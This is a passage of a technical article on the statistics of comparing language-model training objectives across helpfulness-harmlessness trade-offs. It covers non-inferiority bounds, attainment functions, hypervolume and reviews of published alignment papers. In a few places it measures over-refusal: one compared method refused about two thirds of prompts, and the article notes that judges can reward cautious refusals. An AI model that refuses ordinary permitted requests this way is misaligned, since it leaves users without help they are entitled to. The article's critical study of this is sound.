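| 5 | −1.7 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Average | 1.0 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Standard error | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

If the team had trained only the first pair, it would have reported a lead of about 4 points at all three limits. With only the fifth pair, it would have reported a trade-off, with A behind at the strictest limit and ahead at the other two.

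At the 5% limit, the squared deviations from the average add up to 16.2. The standard deviation is therefore $\sqrt{16.2/4} = 2.01$ points, and dividing by $\sqrt5$ gives the standard error of 0.9. Each lower bound is the average lead minus a multiple of the standard error. To show that A is no worse, the team uses 2.132 again. To show that A is better, it divides the 5% risk by three, which raises the multiplier to 3.186:

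| Harm limit | Bound for "no worse" | Bound for "better" |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.0 − 2.132 × 1.1 = −1.35 | 1.0 − 3.186 × 1.1 = −2.50 |
| 5% | 3.2 − 2.132 × 0.9 = 1.28 | 3.2 − 3.186 × 0.9 = 0.33 |
| 10% | 2.4 − 2.132 × 1.0 = 0.27 | 2.4 − 3.186 × 1.0 = −0.79 |

All the bounds in the middle column are above −2, so A is non-inferior at every limit. One bound in the right-hand column is above zero, so A leads at 5%. These results satisfy the decision rule, so the team can say that A's frontier is better than B's at the limits it tested. Because both parts of the rule have to pass, the risk of wrongly reaching this verdict is at most 5%.

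Flipping signs within pairs gives the same answer without relying on the t-distribution. A leads in all five pairs at the 5% limit, and none of the other 31 sign patterns gives as large a t-statistic at any limit. The p-value is therefore 1/32, or 3.1%, which already corrects for testing three limits.

The verdict is still fragile, because even if the true leads and spreads equalled those in the table, a repeat with five new pairs would pass the whole rule only about half to two thirds of the time.

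The bounds also treat the prompts as fixed. Suppose A's true lead at the 5% limit varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 20 points. A test set of 2,000 prompts then adds a standard error of about 0.45 points. Combining this with the 0.9 from training runs gives a total standard error of about 1.0, which lowers the bound for "better" from 0.33 to roughly zero. The team could then claim a lead on these prompts but not on new ones of the same kind.

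### Changing one choice at a time

Each row of the next table changes one part of the plan and leaves the scores as they are:

| Change | Decisive bound | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 at 5% | A dominates, with a lead at 5% |
| Margin of 1 point | −1.35 at 2% | Inconclusive |
| "No worse" bounds also corrected | −2.50 at 2% | Inconclusive |
| 97.5% confidence | −2.05 at 2% | Inconclusive |
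| No correction for leads | 0.27 at 10% | A dominates, with leads at 5% and 10% |
| Leads tested in a fixed order: 5%, 10%, 2% | 0.27 at 10% | A dominates, with leads at 5% and 10% |
| Correction for five limits | −0.17 at 5% | Non-inferior only |

A passes with any margin above 1.35 points, so the verdict depends on whether 2 points is a tolerable loss. EMA advises basing the conclusion on the margin in the plan rather than on the observed bound of 1.35 points. Using the observed bound this way amounts to trying smaller and smaller margins until one fails, which can raise the error rate if the plan includes further tests. The team can still print the bound next to its conclusion.

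If the plan had been to show a lead at every limit, A would have failed at 2%. Switching to non-inferiority then would be what EMA calls "rarely acceptable", because the team would be choosing the margin after seeing the data.

The team needs to correct the three "no worse" lower bounds only if it publishes them as simultaneous bounds. The correction lowers the bound at the 2% limit to −2.50, so A would fail there if anyone applied the 2-point margin to the corrected bounds.

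At the 97.5% confidence that the EMA uses for non-inferiority, the multiplier rises to 2.776 and A misses the margin by 0.05 points. The lead at 5% is no longer significant either, because its corrected bound falls to about −0.4.

Such choices can change the conclusions of clinical trials. Aberegg, Hersh and Samore (2017), in *Empirical Consequences of Current Recommendations for the Design and Interpretation of Noninferiority*, recalculated 182 comparisons from leading medical journals. About a third of the trials had used a less strict significance level than the usual two-sided 5%. Using two-sided 95% intervals throughout changed the conclusion in five comparisons, each time against the new treatment.

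Without the correction for leads, A also appears to lead at 10%, where its p-value is 0.037, but the risk of at least one false lead could then be as high as 15%. *Recommendations for designing and analysing multi-arm non-inferiority trials* notes that the FDA warns of a similar problem in medical trials that have several treatments or outcomes and test both non-inferiority and superiority.

The lead at 10% is still not significant under Holm's method, because its p-value is the second smallest and exceeds the 0.025 threshold for that rank. Testing in a fixed order can make it significant, but only if the team named that order in its plan. With the order 2%, 5%, 10%, the team would have had to stop after the first test and claim no leads.

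Adding two limits would raise the multiplier for leads to 3.747 and remove the lead at 5%, even if A did fairly well at both. A team working from a printed table could lose the lead in the same way. Purdue University's table, for example, has columns for 2% and 1% but not 1.67%, so a cautious reader would use the 1% column.

More training runs would make several of these choices less important. With ten pairs and the same averages and spreads, A would pass a 1-point margin at the 2% limit, with a bound of −0.4. It would also lead at 10% after correction, with a bound of 0.6. The team would have to plan ten pairs from the start, or adjust the tests for analysing the data twice.

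### Adding a limit that only A meets

Suppose the plan had also included a harm limit of 1%. One of A's settings meets it, with a harm rate of 0.5% and a win rate of 42.0%. B's safest setting has a harm rate of 1.5%, so B has no model to compare at this limit. The correction must now cover four limits, which raises the multiplier from 3.186 to 3.495. As a result, A's bound for "better" at the 5% limit falls from 0.33 to 0.05, which is barely enough for a lead.

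The plan must specify how to score the missing model. One option is to use the score of a backup. *Recent Developments in Security-Constrained AC Optimal Power Flow* (2022) describes a competition for software that plans the operation of power grids, in which some programs returned no usable solution. The organisers calculated a "worst-case" solution for each problem from a pre-specified operating point, and gave its score to any program that failed or did worse. They reasoned that a grid operator needs a reliable backup anyway.

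B's backup could be an older model that meets the 1% limit and wins 41.0% of comparisons. A then leads by 1.0 point, with a standard error of 0.9 from A's five runs alone. The bound is −0.92 for "no worse" and −2.15 for "better", so A is non-inferior at the 1% limit but not shown to be better there. A still dominates B because it has a narrow lead at the 5% limit.

If the backup were a model that refuses everything, A's lead at 1% would be 39 points, so the team must name the backup in the plan.

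The other option ranks meeting the limit above helpfulness. *Multiobjective Optimization Differential Evolution Enhanced with Principle Component Analysis for Constrained Optimization* (2018) gives the rules of a 2017 contest between optimisation algorithms. When the contest compared median solutions, it ranked those that met the constraints first, by objective value, and then the rest, by the size of their violation.

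The contest ranked measured values without testing whether the differences could be due to chance. A team comparing objectives also needs A's upper bound on harm to be below the limit and the lower bounds for all of B's settings to be above it. A win at the 1% limit is one of four possible leads, so these bounds need the multiplier of 3.495 too. With standard errors of 0.1 points, A's upper bound is 0.85% and the lower bound for B's safest setting is 1.15%. If B's other settings also have lower bounds above 1%, A leads at the 1% limit.

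Both options give the same overall verdict here, but for different reasons. With the older model as backup, A's dominance depends on a bound of 0.05 at the 5% limit. If meeting the limit counts as a win, A would dominate even without its lead at 5%.

### Verdicts and the sentences they support

The rules below cover the remaining outcomes. In them, an "ordinary" bound uses a multiplier of 2.132 and a "corrected" bound uses 3.186. A lower bound subtracts that multiple of the standard error from the estimate, and an upper bound adds it.

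| Verdict | Bounds that produce it | What a paper could print |
|---|---|---|
| A dominates | Every ordinary lower bound is above −2, and at least one corrected lower bound is above 0 | If A trailed B at any of the three harm limits, it was by less than 2 points, and A was more helpful at 5%. |
| Non-inferior only | Every ordinary lower bound is above −2, but no corrected lower bound is above 0 | If A trailed B at any of the three harm limits, it was by less than 2 points. We did not show that A was more helpful at any of them. |
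| Real trade-off | An ordinary lower bound is −2 or less; a corrected lower bound is above 0 at one limit and a corrected upper bound is below 0 at another | A was more helpful at 5% and B was more helpful at 2%. |
| Inconclusive | An ordinary lower bound is −2 or less, without the evidence for a trade-off | We could not rule out that A trails B by 2 points or more at the 2% limit. |
| Infeasible | At one limit, A has a harm bound below the limit and all of B's settings have harm bounds above it | A met the 1% limit. None of the settings we tried for B did. |

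Changing one result in the example can produce each of the three verdicts in the middle rows. If the standard error at the 5% limit were 1.1, the corrected bound there would be −0.3 and A would be non-inferior only. If the standard error at the 2% limit were 1.6, the ordinary bound there would be −2.4 and the comparison would be inconclusive. If A trailed by 4.0 points at the 2% limit with a standard error of 0.9, the corrected upper bound there would be −1.1, which would show a real trade-off.

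The infeasible verdict applies to a single limit and appears alongside the verdict for the others.

The table needs upper bounds because a scheme based only on the margin can hide losses. CONSORT, a reporting standard for clinical trials, sorts non-inferiority results by where the confidence interval lies relative to zero and the margin. Aberegg and colleagues found that this favours the new treatment. All 28 comparisons in which the new treatment was significantly better counted as superior. Of the 22 in which it was significantly worse, only four counted as inferior, while 15 counted as inconclusive and three as non-inferior. In one trial, antibiotics for appendicitis failed 27 percentage points more often than surgery, but the result still counted as inconclusive because the interval included the 24-point margin.

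The rule for dominance has a similar weakness. If A trailed B by 0.9 points at the 2% limit with a standard error of 0.25, the ordinary lower bound would be −1.4 and the corrected upper bound −0.1. A would still count as dominant under the rule, so the paper would have to add that A was slightly less helpful than B at the strictest limit.

An accurate summary of the original example would read, "With one base model and one judge, any loss of helpfulness from using A was smaller than our margin of 2 points at harm limits of 2%, 5% and 10%. At 5%, A was more helpful by 3.2 points (corrected 95% lower bound 0.3, five pairs of training runs)." Chen and colleagues summarise their results for RACO as "a more favorable trade-off between the two objectives", which gives no harm limit, margin or range of uncertainty.

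Even the longer summary covers only the three limits it names. Based on the estimated win rates, A could trail by up to 4 points (49.0% against 53.0%) at a limit between 2% and 5%, but not at one between 5% and 10%.

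## Tests that compare whole frontiers at once

A test at three harm limits cannot rule out that A does worse than B between those limits, and its result depends on which limits the team chooses. Other fields have methods that use the whole frontier. These include attainment functions and hypervolume, from research on optimisation algorithms; the share of resampled datasets in which a method stays undominated; and econometric tests for trade-offs between fairness and accuracy. Most of these methods do not test whether A's frontier dominates B's, so a significant result can easily be mistaken for evidence that it does.

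### Attainment functions

Multi-objective optimisers search for good trade-offs between several scores. Many use random numbers, so every run returns a different set of solutions, much as every training seed gives a different sweep. Grunert da Fonseca, Fonseca and Hall (2001) point out in *Inferential performance assessment of stochastic optimisers and the attainment function* that averaging these solutions can mislead, because the average of several undominated points can lie beyond anything achievable if the frontier curves inward. They count successes instead, an approach that goes back to Fonseca and Fleming in 1996.

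For training objectives, a goal is a harm limit $c$ together with a win rate $h$. A sweep attains the goal if at least one of its models has a harm rate of at most $c$ and a win rate of at least $h$. The attainment function gives the probability of this for a sweep with a new training seed:

$$\alpha_A(c,h) = P(\text{a sweep of A attains the goal } (c,h))$$

The estimate is the share of sweeps that attained the goal. If four of A's five sweeps contain a model with a harm rate of at most 4% and a win rate of at least 55%, the estimate at that goal is 0.8. Holding $c$ fixed and varying $h$ shows how the best win rate under that harm limit differs between seeds, which $H_A(c)$ doesn't show because it is a single number.

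Attainment functions also make good plots. A line through the hardest goals that half the sweeps attain shows a typical frontier, and further lines show the best and worst sweeps. *HW-GPT-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of language-model architectures, uses such plots because overlaying the frontiers from several seeds does not show clearly how they vary. Another advantage is that nobody has to choose targets beforehand, as López-Ibáñez, Vermetten and colleagues (2024) note in *Using the Empirical Attainment Function for Analyzing Single-objective Black-box Optimization Algorithms*.

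Fonseca, Grunert da Fonseca and Paquete (2005), in *Exploring the Performance of Stochastic Multiobjective Optimisers with the Second-Order Attainment Function*, test the null hypothesis that two attainment functions are equal at every goal. Applied to two objectives, the test works as follows:

1. Find the largest gap between the two estimated functions, $D = \max |\hat\alpha_A(c,h) - \hat\alpha_B(c,h)|$, over all goals.
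2. Pool the sweeps of both objectives and reassign the labels A and B at random, keeping each sweep whole.
3. Recalculate the largest gap, and repeat for many reassignments.
4. Take as the p-value the share of reassignments with a gap at least as large as the original one.

The test needs many runs. Fonseca and colleagues ran two versions of a genetic algorithm 21 times each on a controller design problem. The largest gap was 0.571, meaning that at some goal one version succeeded in 12 more of its 21 runs than the other, but the p-value was still 0.091.

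With five sweeps per objective, there are 252 ways to assign the labels. Swapping every label leaves the gap unchanged, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/252, or 0.8%. Unless some sweeps tie, the result can be significant at 5% only if all five sweeps of one objective attain a goal that none of the other's do. A gap of 0.8 is too small, because even at a single harm limit 20 of the 252 assignments give a gap at least that large, which puts the p-value at 7.9% or more.

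Suppose A's best win rate is on average 3 points above B's at every limit, and each has a standard deviation of 2 points between seeds. If the sweeps rank in the same order at every limit, the test detects the difference only 19% of the time. A two-sided t-test at one limit detects it about 55% of the time.

If the team matched the sweeps by seed, it may swap labels only within pairs. With five pairs, the smallest possible p-value of this two-sided test is 2/32, or 6.3%, so the test cannot reject at the 5% level. A sixth pair lowers the minimum to 3.1%.

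A rejection means that the two functions differ somewhere. The test can reject if A does better at a limit of 2% and B at 10%, just as it can if A does better everywhere. The team can look up which objective leads at the goals with the largest gaps, but the p-value does not support a claim about any particular goal, because the test controls the error rate only when the two objectives behave identically.

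Two objectives with equal attainment functions can still differ in which goals a single sweep attains together. Suppose half of the sweeps of each objective attain a strict goal (2% harm, 48% wins) and half attain a looser one (6% harm, 60% wins). With A, the same sweeps attain both goals, while with B every sweep attains exactly one. A developer who wants a cautious model and a more permissive one from the same sweep should prefer A. Fonseca and colleagues therefore also compare the probability that one run attains two given goals together. In the controller example, the difference in this probability was significant (p = 0.016).

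### Hypervolume

Hypervolume reduces a set of models to one number. With two scores it is an area: the part of the trade-off plot that the models dominate, up to a reference point with a high harm rate $R$ and a low win rate $w$. For a frontier $H(c)$,

$$V = \int_0^R \max\{H(c) - w,\ 0\}\, dc$$

where a limit that no model meets adds nothing. The difference between two areas is therefore $D(c)$ added up over all harm limits from 0 to $R$, with $w$ in place of any missing or lower win rate. Dividing by $R$ gives an average lead in points of win rate.

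Suppose objective A has one model with a harm rate of 1% and a win rate of 46%, and another with 4% and 54%. Objective B has models with 3% and 50%, and with 6% and 60%. With the reference point at 10% harm and 40% wins, A's area is $3 \times 6 + 6 \times 14 = 102$ and B's is $3 \times 10 + 4 \times 20 = 110$. Moving the reference point in either direction reverses the ranking:

| Reference point | Area of A | Area of B |
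|---|---|---|
| 10% harm, 40% wins | 102 | 110 |
| 8% harm, 40% wins | 74 | 70 |
| 10% harm, 30% wins | 192 | 180 |

A higher reference harm rate favours B, whose most helpful model wins more often, while a lower reference win rate favours A, which has the safest model. The scale also affects the result, and A leads by 21.1 to 17.1 when harm is on a logarithmic scale and the reference point is the original one. Attainment functions do not have this problem, because they depend only on whether a model reaches a goal.

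B has the larger area in the first row, but its frontier does not dominate A's. With a harm limit of 4%, B trails by 4 points, and below 3% it has no model. A larger area therefore cannot establish dominance. However, if A's frontier is at least as good as B's at every limit, A's area is at least as large for every reference point, so strong evidence that A's area is smaller is also strong evidence that A's frontier does not dominate B's. Fonseca and colleagues cite a more general result that no finite list of such summary scores can fully describe a set of trade-offs.

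A reference point can also hide a large improvement. *APEX* (2026), which trains an image generator on four scores, uses the untrained model's scores as the reference point for hypervolume. One comparison model was trained only to render text, and its accuracy on that task rose from 0.59 to 0.92. Its hypervolume was still zero, because its image quality fell from 4.07 to 4.06 and its aesthetic score from 5.39 to 5.32. For helpfulness and harmlessness, a natural reference point is the win rate of the operator's backup model and the highest harm rate anyone would tolerate, both fixed before training.

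To get a confidence interval for the difference, the team calculates one area per sweep and treats it like any other score. Suppose five pairs of sweeps, matched by seed, give differences in area (A minus B) of 14, 3, 9, −2 and 11. The mean is 7 and the standard error is 2.88, so the one-sided 95% lower bound is $7 - 2.132 \times 2.88$, or about 0.9. If the area covers harm limits from 0 to 10%, dividing by 10 gives A an average lead of 0.7 points of win rate, with a lower bound of 0.09.

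*When the implementation matters more than the algorithm* (2026), a comparison of optimisers in engineering design tools, reports bootstrap intervals for the median hypervolume and exact rank tests with a Holm correction. *EvoPref* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) also reports medians, over 30 runs of a method for aligning language models. The bootstrap interval for a median is crude when there are few runs. With five sweeps, a nominal 95% interval runs from the smallest hypervolume to the largest and contains the true median about 94% of the time.

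Adding a model to a sweep can never shrink the area, so both objectives need sweeps of the same size. As in tests at a single harm limit, the team should choose the models on one set of prompts and calculate the areas on another.

### How often a method stays on the front

Resampling can also show how stable a method's place on the frontier is. In *ROM*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a detector that stops a reasoning model once it has reached a correct answer and is only repeating or rechecking it. They compared it with up to ten other methods on accuracy and answer length, and it was undominated in all 25 combinations of model and benchmark.

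To check this, they drew 20,000 bootstrap samples of the test problems for each combination, using the same samples for every method. For each sample, they recalculated the scores and recorded whether any other method dominated theirs by being at least as accurate and at least as short, and better on one of the two. Across combinations, their method stayed undominated in 94% to 100% of samples, with an average of 99.2%.

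Wang and colleagues call this share the probability that their method lies on the front, but it actually measures how sensitive the observed result is to the choice of problems. The bootstrap uses the observed scores as if they were the true ones. Chance also tends to make methods look undominated, because a rival must beat a method on both scores to dominate it.

Suppose that a rival is better on both scores by a negligible amount, and that the errors in the two scores are independent. On average, the rival will be ahead on both in only about a quarter of bootstrap samples, so the worse method remains undominated in about 75% of them. About 20% of the time, it remains undominated in 95% or more. Using 95% as the threshold for a test at the 5% level would therefore give about four times the intended error rate.

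Wang and colleagues also did not retrain the detector with new seeds, so the shares apply only to the detectors they had.

A team can easily build a valid test from ordinary confidence bounds. For each rival, the team must show that its method leads on at least one of the two scores, testing each score at a 2.5% error rate. Because this is an intersection-union test, it needs no further correction for the number of rivals.

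Even certainty that a model is on the frontier can be uninformative, since a model that refuses everything is usually undominated too. The paired tests in the ROM study are more informative. Compared with letting the model finish normally, the study's method gave significantly shorter answers in all 25 combinations and significantly higher accuracy in 14, with no significant loss of accuracy in any.

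### Fairness–accuracy frontiers in econometrics

Under US law, a hiring or lending rule that disadvantages a protected group can be legal if it serves a legitimate business need, but not if a less discriminatory rule would serve the same need. To apply this standard to an algorithm, a court has to know whether the algorithm is on the frontier between fairness and accuracy.

In *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Liu and Molinari (2024) estimate this frontier from a sample of people whose outcomes are known. An algorithm gives each person a probability of, say, getting a loan, and is scored on its average error in each of two groups. Because the probabilities can take any value, a mixture of algorithms is also an algorithm, so the set of achievable scores is convex. Liu and Molinari describe this set by its support function, which gives how far the set extends in each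 direction.

The null hypothesis of one of their tests is that an existing algorithm is on the frontier. If it is, a straight line can separate the achievable scores from the region of scores that would improve on the algorithm's. Rejecting the null hypothesis means concluding that no such line exists, and therefore that a better algorithm exists.

Another test checks whether forbidding an algorithm to use group identity makes every point on a frontier worse. Under a mild condition, earlier theory shows that the answer depends on two algorithms that do not use group identity, one with the lowest possible error for the first group and one with the lowest for the second. If each has a lower error for the group whose error it minimises than for the other group, the ban makes the whole frontier worse. The test therefore only has to locate these two points, but no comparable theorem exists for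 two training objectives.

Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, extend this work to confidence sets for the frontier and to missing outcomes. A bank, for example, never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid a loan. Scores are similarly missing when a judge refuses to score an answer.

To use support functions for helpfulness and harmlessness, the team would have to allow random mixtures of models. A's frontier is then nowhere worse than B's exactly when

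$$\max_s\,[(1-v)\,h_A(s) - v\,r_A(s)] \;\ge\; \max_s\,[(1-v)\,h_B(s) - v\,r_B(s)]$$

for every weight $v$ from 0 to 1. The statistics would have to change as well. Liu and Molinari can calculate the errors of any algorithm from one sample of people, but nobody can calculate the harm rate of a model that nobody has trained. The uncertainty must therefore cover training seeds as well as prompts. Their method also assumes that the data vary smoothly enough to give the achievable set a smooth edge. A sweep of five models gives a polygon, and at its flat edges two models tie for the best weighted score.

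Such ties can make the bootstrap unreliable. In *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024) note that the bootstrap can fail wherever a statistic has a kink. They had to prove a new result because their measure of fairness contains an absolute value. The share of samples in which a method stays on the front has a similar weakness, because a method switches abruptly between being on the front and off it at a tie.

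Auerbach and colleagues propose a procedure that would be easier to adapt. They split the data at random, use one half to look for an algorithm that improves on the existing one, and use the other half to test whether it is better on every criterion. The null hypothesis is that no permitted algorithm improves on the existing one by the stated amounts. Because a single split can give a favourable result by chance, they repeat the process and reject the null only if the median p-value is below $\alpha/2$.

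The factor of one half keeps the error rate at or below $\alpha$. If the null hypothesis is true, on average at most $\alpha/2$ of the p-values fall below $\alpha/2$. The median falls below $\alpha/2$ only if at least half of the p-values do, which happens with probability at most $(\alpha/2)/(1/2) = \alpha$. Auerbach and colleagues also prove that combining splits makes the test harder to manipulate, because an analyst can otherwise keep splitting the data until one split gives the desired answer. They applied the test to a hospital's algorithm for choosing patients for extra care, and found that the algorithm could be made much fairer without losing accuracy.

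For two training objectives, the existing algorithm becomes one of B's models, and the candidates are the models in A's sweep. The required improvements can be negative, so the same test can allow a non-inferiority margin on each score. The team would choose a match from A's sweep for every setting in B's sweep, retrain both with new seeds, and test them on new prompts. It would then have to show that A's harm rate is at most $\varepsilon$ higher than B's and its win rate at most $\delta$ lower. If every match passes, then for every harm limit $c$ that B can meet,

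$$H_A(c+\varepsilon) \ge H_B(c) - \delta$$

This covers the gaps between the limits on any list. It is another intersection-union test, so the bounds need no correction, but with five settings for B, all ten bounds have to succeed.

### Which method answers which question

| Question | Method | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Is A no worse at the limits that matter, and better at one of them? | Bounds at each harm limit | Dominance at those limits, within the margin |
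| Do the objectives differ in the goals their sweeps reach? | Largest gap between attainment functions | A difference at some goal, in either direction |
| Is A more helpful on average over a range of limits? | Hypervolume with a bound from paired sweeps | A larger average lead, for one reference point and scale |
| Is a model undominated by its rivals? | A lead over each rival on at least one score | A place on the frontier among the models compared |
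| Can A match everything B achieves? | A match from A for every setting of B | No loss beyond the margins at any limit |

With only five seeds, attainment functions are more useful as plots than as tests. The plan should name one of the five methods as the basis for the main claim.

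## How published comparisons report the trade-off

Five papers from 2025 and 2026 illustrate how researchers report the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. They are not a random sample, so they cannot show how common any practice is.

Three of them change how a model learns from preferences. BSO, from Nguyen and colleagues, is a family of losses that includes SafeDPO as a special case. PD-DPO, from *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025), first trains a model for helpfulness with ordinary DPO, then uses it to guide a second model that learns from preferences about harm. *OrthAlign* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the one that compared reward models) trains for one quality at a time and restricts each later round to changes that should barely affect what the model learned before.

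The other two methods let a user adjust the balance after training. LambdaMix, from *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026), trains two adapters (small add-on modules), one for each quality, and the user chooses how to mix them. *Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026) leaves the main model unchanged. At each step of an answer, a smaller model proposes seven continuations, three adapters score them for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and a tournament helps to decide which one to use. This is a decoding method, which changes how a model produces answers, so its results are not direct evidence about training objectives. It is still a useful contrast because its main comparison includes significance tests.

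| | BSO | PD-DPO | OrthAlign | LambdaMix | Swiss-Knife |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Frontier moves outward on both models | State-of-the-art trade-off | Highest average of the scores | Larger hypervolume than all steerable and merged rivals | Best balanced frontier of six methods |
| Base models | Two (0.5 and 3 billion parameters) | One (7 billion) | Two (Llama-3 and Mistral) | Four (4 to 27 billion) | One (7 billion) |
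| Test prompts | About 3,000 from PKU-SafeRLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF and TruthfulQA | AdvBench, AlpacaEval and TruthfulQA | PKU-SafeRLHF | 120 from two public sources |
| Settings of the new method | 13, on the smaller model only | 4 fixed weights and an adaptive version | 1 in the main comparison | 11 | 7 |
| Settings of each rival | Not stated | 1 | 1 | Up to 11 | 7 |
| Training seeds | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated for the main comparison | None given with the main results | No repeated training mentioned |
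| Intervals | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | None given with the main results | For some differences |
| Correction for several tests | No tests | No tests | No tests | No tests given with the main results | Not stated |
| Margin for "no worse" | None | None | None | None | None |
| Missed harm limits | No limit set | Cost threshold in training, no verdict on the final model | No limit set | No limit set | No limit set |

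None of the five evaluations uses a harm limit or a non-inferiority margin, so none tests dominance as defined earlier. The papers contain useful evidence, but readers have to work out which claims it supports.

### An average can hide a loss

To measure harmlessness, Lin and colleagues used AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful requests. For helpfulness they used a win rate on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. These are some of their results for Llama-3 with one of two sets of helpfulness data:

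| Method | Harmless answers | Win rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| OrthAlign | 88.07% | 69.93% | 79.00 |
| Knots (merges separately trained models) | 85.50% | 59.70% | 72.60 |
| DPO | 66.53% | 72.29% | 69.41 |
| MODPO (adds the aims with a weight) | 49.50% | 79.00% | 64.25 |

OrthAlign has the highest average, but MODPO's win rate is 9 points higher and DPO's is 2 points higher. Throughout the paper's two-objective results, OrthAlign was the most harmless method in all four combinations of base model and helpfulness data, but never the most helpful. It beat a rival on both scores in 17 of 28 pairings and was less helpful in the other 11.

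The best method depends on the harm limit. If at most 15% of answers to these requests may be harmful, only OrthAlign and Knots qualify, and OrthAlign's win rate is 10 points higher. No method meets a 10% limit. At a 35% limit, DPO would be the best choice, although few developers would accept a model that answers a third of plainly harmful requests. OrthAlign therefore has an advantage at the stricter limits that some method meets, but this does not show that it has the best balance overall.

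MODPO also appears at only one setting, with equal weights on the two aims. The weights are adjustable so that users can move along the frontier, and a larger weight on harmlessness might have produced a much safer model. The table compares four models but does not show how the four frontiers compare.

The average obscures even more in Lin and colleagues' test of training order. Training for harmlessness first gave 88.07% harmless answers and a 71.12% win rate, while the reverse order gave 92.69% and 61.87%. The averages are close, at 79.6 and 77.3, and Lin and colleagues conclude that the method is robust to training order. But the win rate, which measures helpfulness, was 9 points lower in the reverse order, a difference that would matter to anyone using the model. About a point of that difference may be noise or an error, because the paper's main two-objective table gives 69.93% for what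 appears to be the same model that scored 71.12% here.

### A harmonic mean and many small p-values

Karmakar and colleagues combined quality $q$, safety $s$ and honesty $t$, each on a scale from 0 to 1, into a harmonic mean:

$$F = \frac{3}{1/q + 1/s + 1/t}$$

One low score pulls a harmonic mean down more than an ordinary average, so a method cannot do well by excelling at one quality alone. Here are three of the six methods:

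| Method | Quality | Safety | Honesty | Harmonic mean | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss-Knife | 0.800 | 0.964 | 0.677 | 0.797 | 27.5% |
| Unsteered model | 0.696 | 0.975 | 0.651 | 0.750 | 29.9% |
| MOD (blends several models' predictions) | 0.348 | 0.991 | 0.410 | 0.474 | 66.6% |

MOD was the safest method, but it refused about two thirds of prompts. Only a third of the prompts came from a harmlessness test, so MOD must have refused about half or more of the others. Someone who saw only the safety column would choose a model that is little use for ordinary questions. The harmonic mean correctly ranks MOD last.

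The harmonic mean is much less sensitive to a loss of safety, because safety is already close to 1. With the same quality and honesty, Swiss-Knife's safety could have fallen from 0.964 to about 0.79 before its harmonic mean dropped to that of the unsteered model. The actual loss was only 0.011, but the safety score is 1 minus the average of the judge's ratings for toxicity and harmfulness, and that average rose by 44%, from 0.025 to 0.036. Deciding whether this increase is acceptable requires a non-inferiority margin, which the paper doesn't set.

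The p-value for Swiss-Knife's lead over the unsteered model is $2.5 \times 10^{-15}$. The test counts 840 pairs of answers, but these come from 120 prompts, each answered under seven weightings of the three qualities. In the worst case, where all seven differences for each prompt are identical, the p-value would be about 0.003, or about 0.014 after a Bonferroni correction for the five rivals. The lead in harmonic mean on prompts of this kind is therefore well established, but the test does not show whether newly trained adapters would do as well.

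The paper's introduction also reports 47% less toxicity than with a simpler way of choosing between the candidates, but this headline result is more fragile. On 125 prompts, the average toxicity rating fell from 0.089 to 0.047 ($p = 0.011$), and the number of highly toxic answers fell from nine to four. The judge rated these answers on six safety-related scales. If a drop on any of the six could have become the headline result, the Bonferroni threshold is $0.05/6 \approx 0.0083$, and the toxicity result is not significant.

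The seven weightings also produced nearly the same operating point, so they trace little of a frontier. Swiss-Knife's safety was 0.955 with all the weight on helpfulness and 0.973 with all of it on harmlessness. Its harmonic mean varied by 0.028 across the weightings, while that of the unsteered model, which ignores the weights, varied by 0.030. Karmakar and colleagues acknowledge that the steering is weak.

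Different summary scores can also rank the same methods differently. Rewarded Soups, which averages the weights of specialised models, ranks fourth of the six by harmonic mean but second by hypervolume. It collapsed when all the preference weight was on harmlessness, which lowered its harmonic mean, but hypervolume doesn't penalise one bad setting if the others are good.

### When both scores rise together

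Du and colleagues had GPT-4 compare different models' answers to prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF test set, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and converted the results to Elo ratings. Models with higher harmlessness ratings tended to have higher helpfulness ratings too, so there was no visible trade-off. Du and colleagues suggest that this is because the questions are safety-sensitive and GPT-4 tends to rate a safer answer as more helpful.

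The judge's instructions may also have contributed. Under the harmlessness prompt, once an answer is safe, it should try to offer more helpful information, so the harmlessness score partly rewards helpfulness. OrthAlign's judge, by contrast, was told to rate helpfulness only by how well an answer addresses the question and to disregard any harm. A detailed answer to a dangerous question could therefore count as very helpful in OrthAlign and unhelpful in the other study.

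The trade-off appeared in the same paper when trained scorers, rather than GPT-4, rated the answers. When Du and colleagues cut the data for the helpfulness stage to 1%, the harmlessness score rose from 10.6 to 12.1 and the helpfulness score fell from 0.14 to −0.69. The Elo ratings therefore probably showed no trade-off because of how GPT-4 judged the answers.

If a judge gives safe refusals credit for helpfulness, a new objective can appear to improve both helpfulness and harmlessness just by making a model more cautious. BSO and LambdaMix could also have a version of this problem, because both measure helpfulness on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, and a gain there might not carry over to everyday requests.

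### What a sweep adds

A sweep lets readers see whether a method is better over a range or only at one point. It also gives researchers more results to choose from, so they need to explain how they chose.

The adaptive version of PD-DPO raises or lowers its weight on harm during training, depending on whether the average cost is above a threshold. Du and colleagues tried four thresholds and scored the models on test prompts, with higher numbers better in both columns:

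| Cost threshold | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 2.5 | −12.3 |
| 1.495 | −3.0 | −10.0 |
| 1.5 | −4.5 | −4.3 |
| 1.6 | −5.6 | 1.7 |

They chose 1.495 because it gave a good trade-off. Since the table uses the test set, the selection effect described earlier inflates the final score. The result is also strangely sensitive to the threshold. Raising it by 0.005, to 1.5, changed helpfulness by 5.7 points, almost as much as raising it by a further 0.1. Differences between training runs could explain this, but readers can't check without repeated runs.

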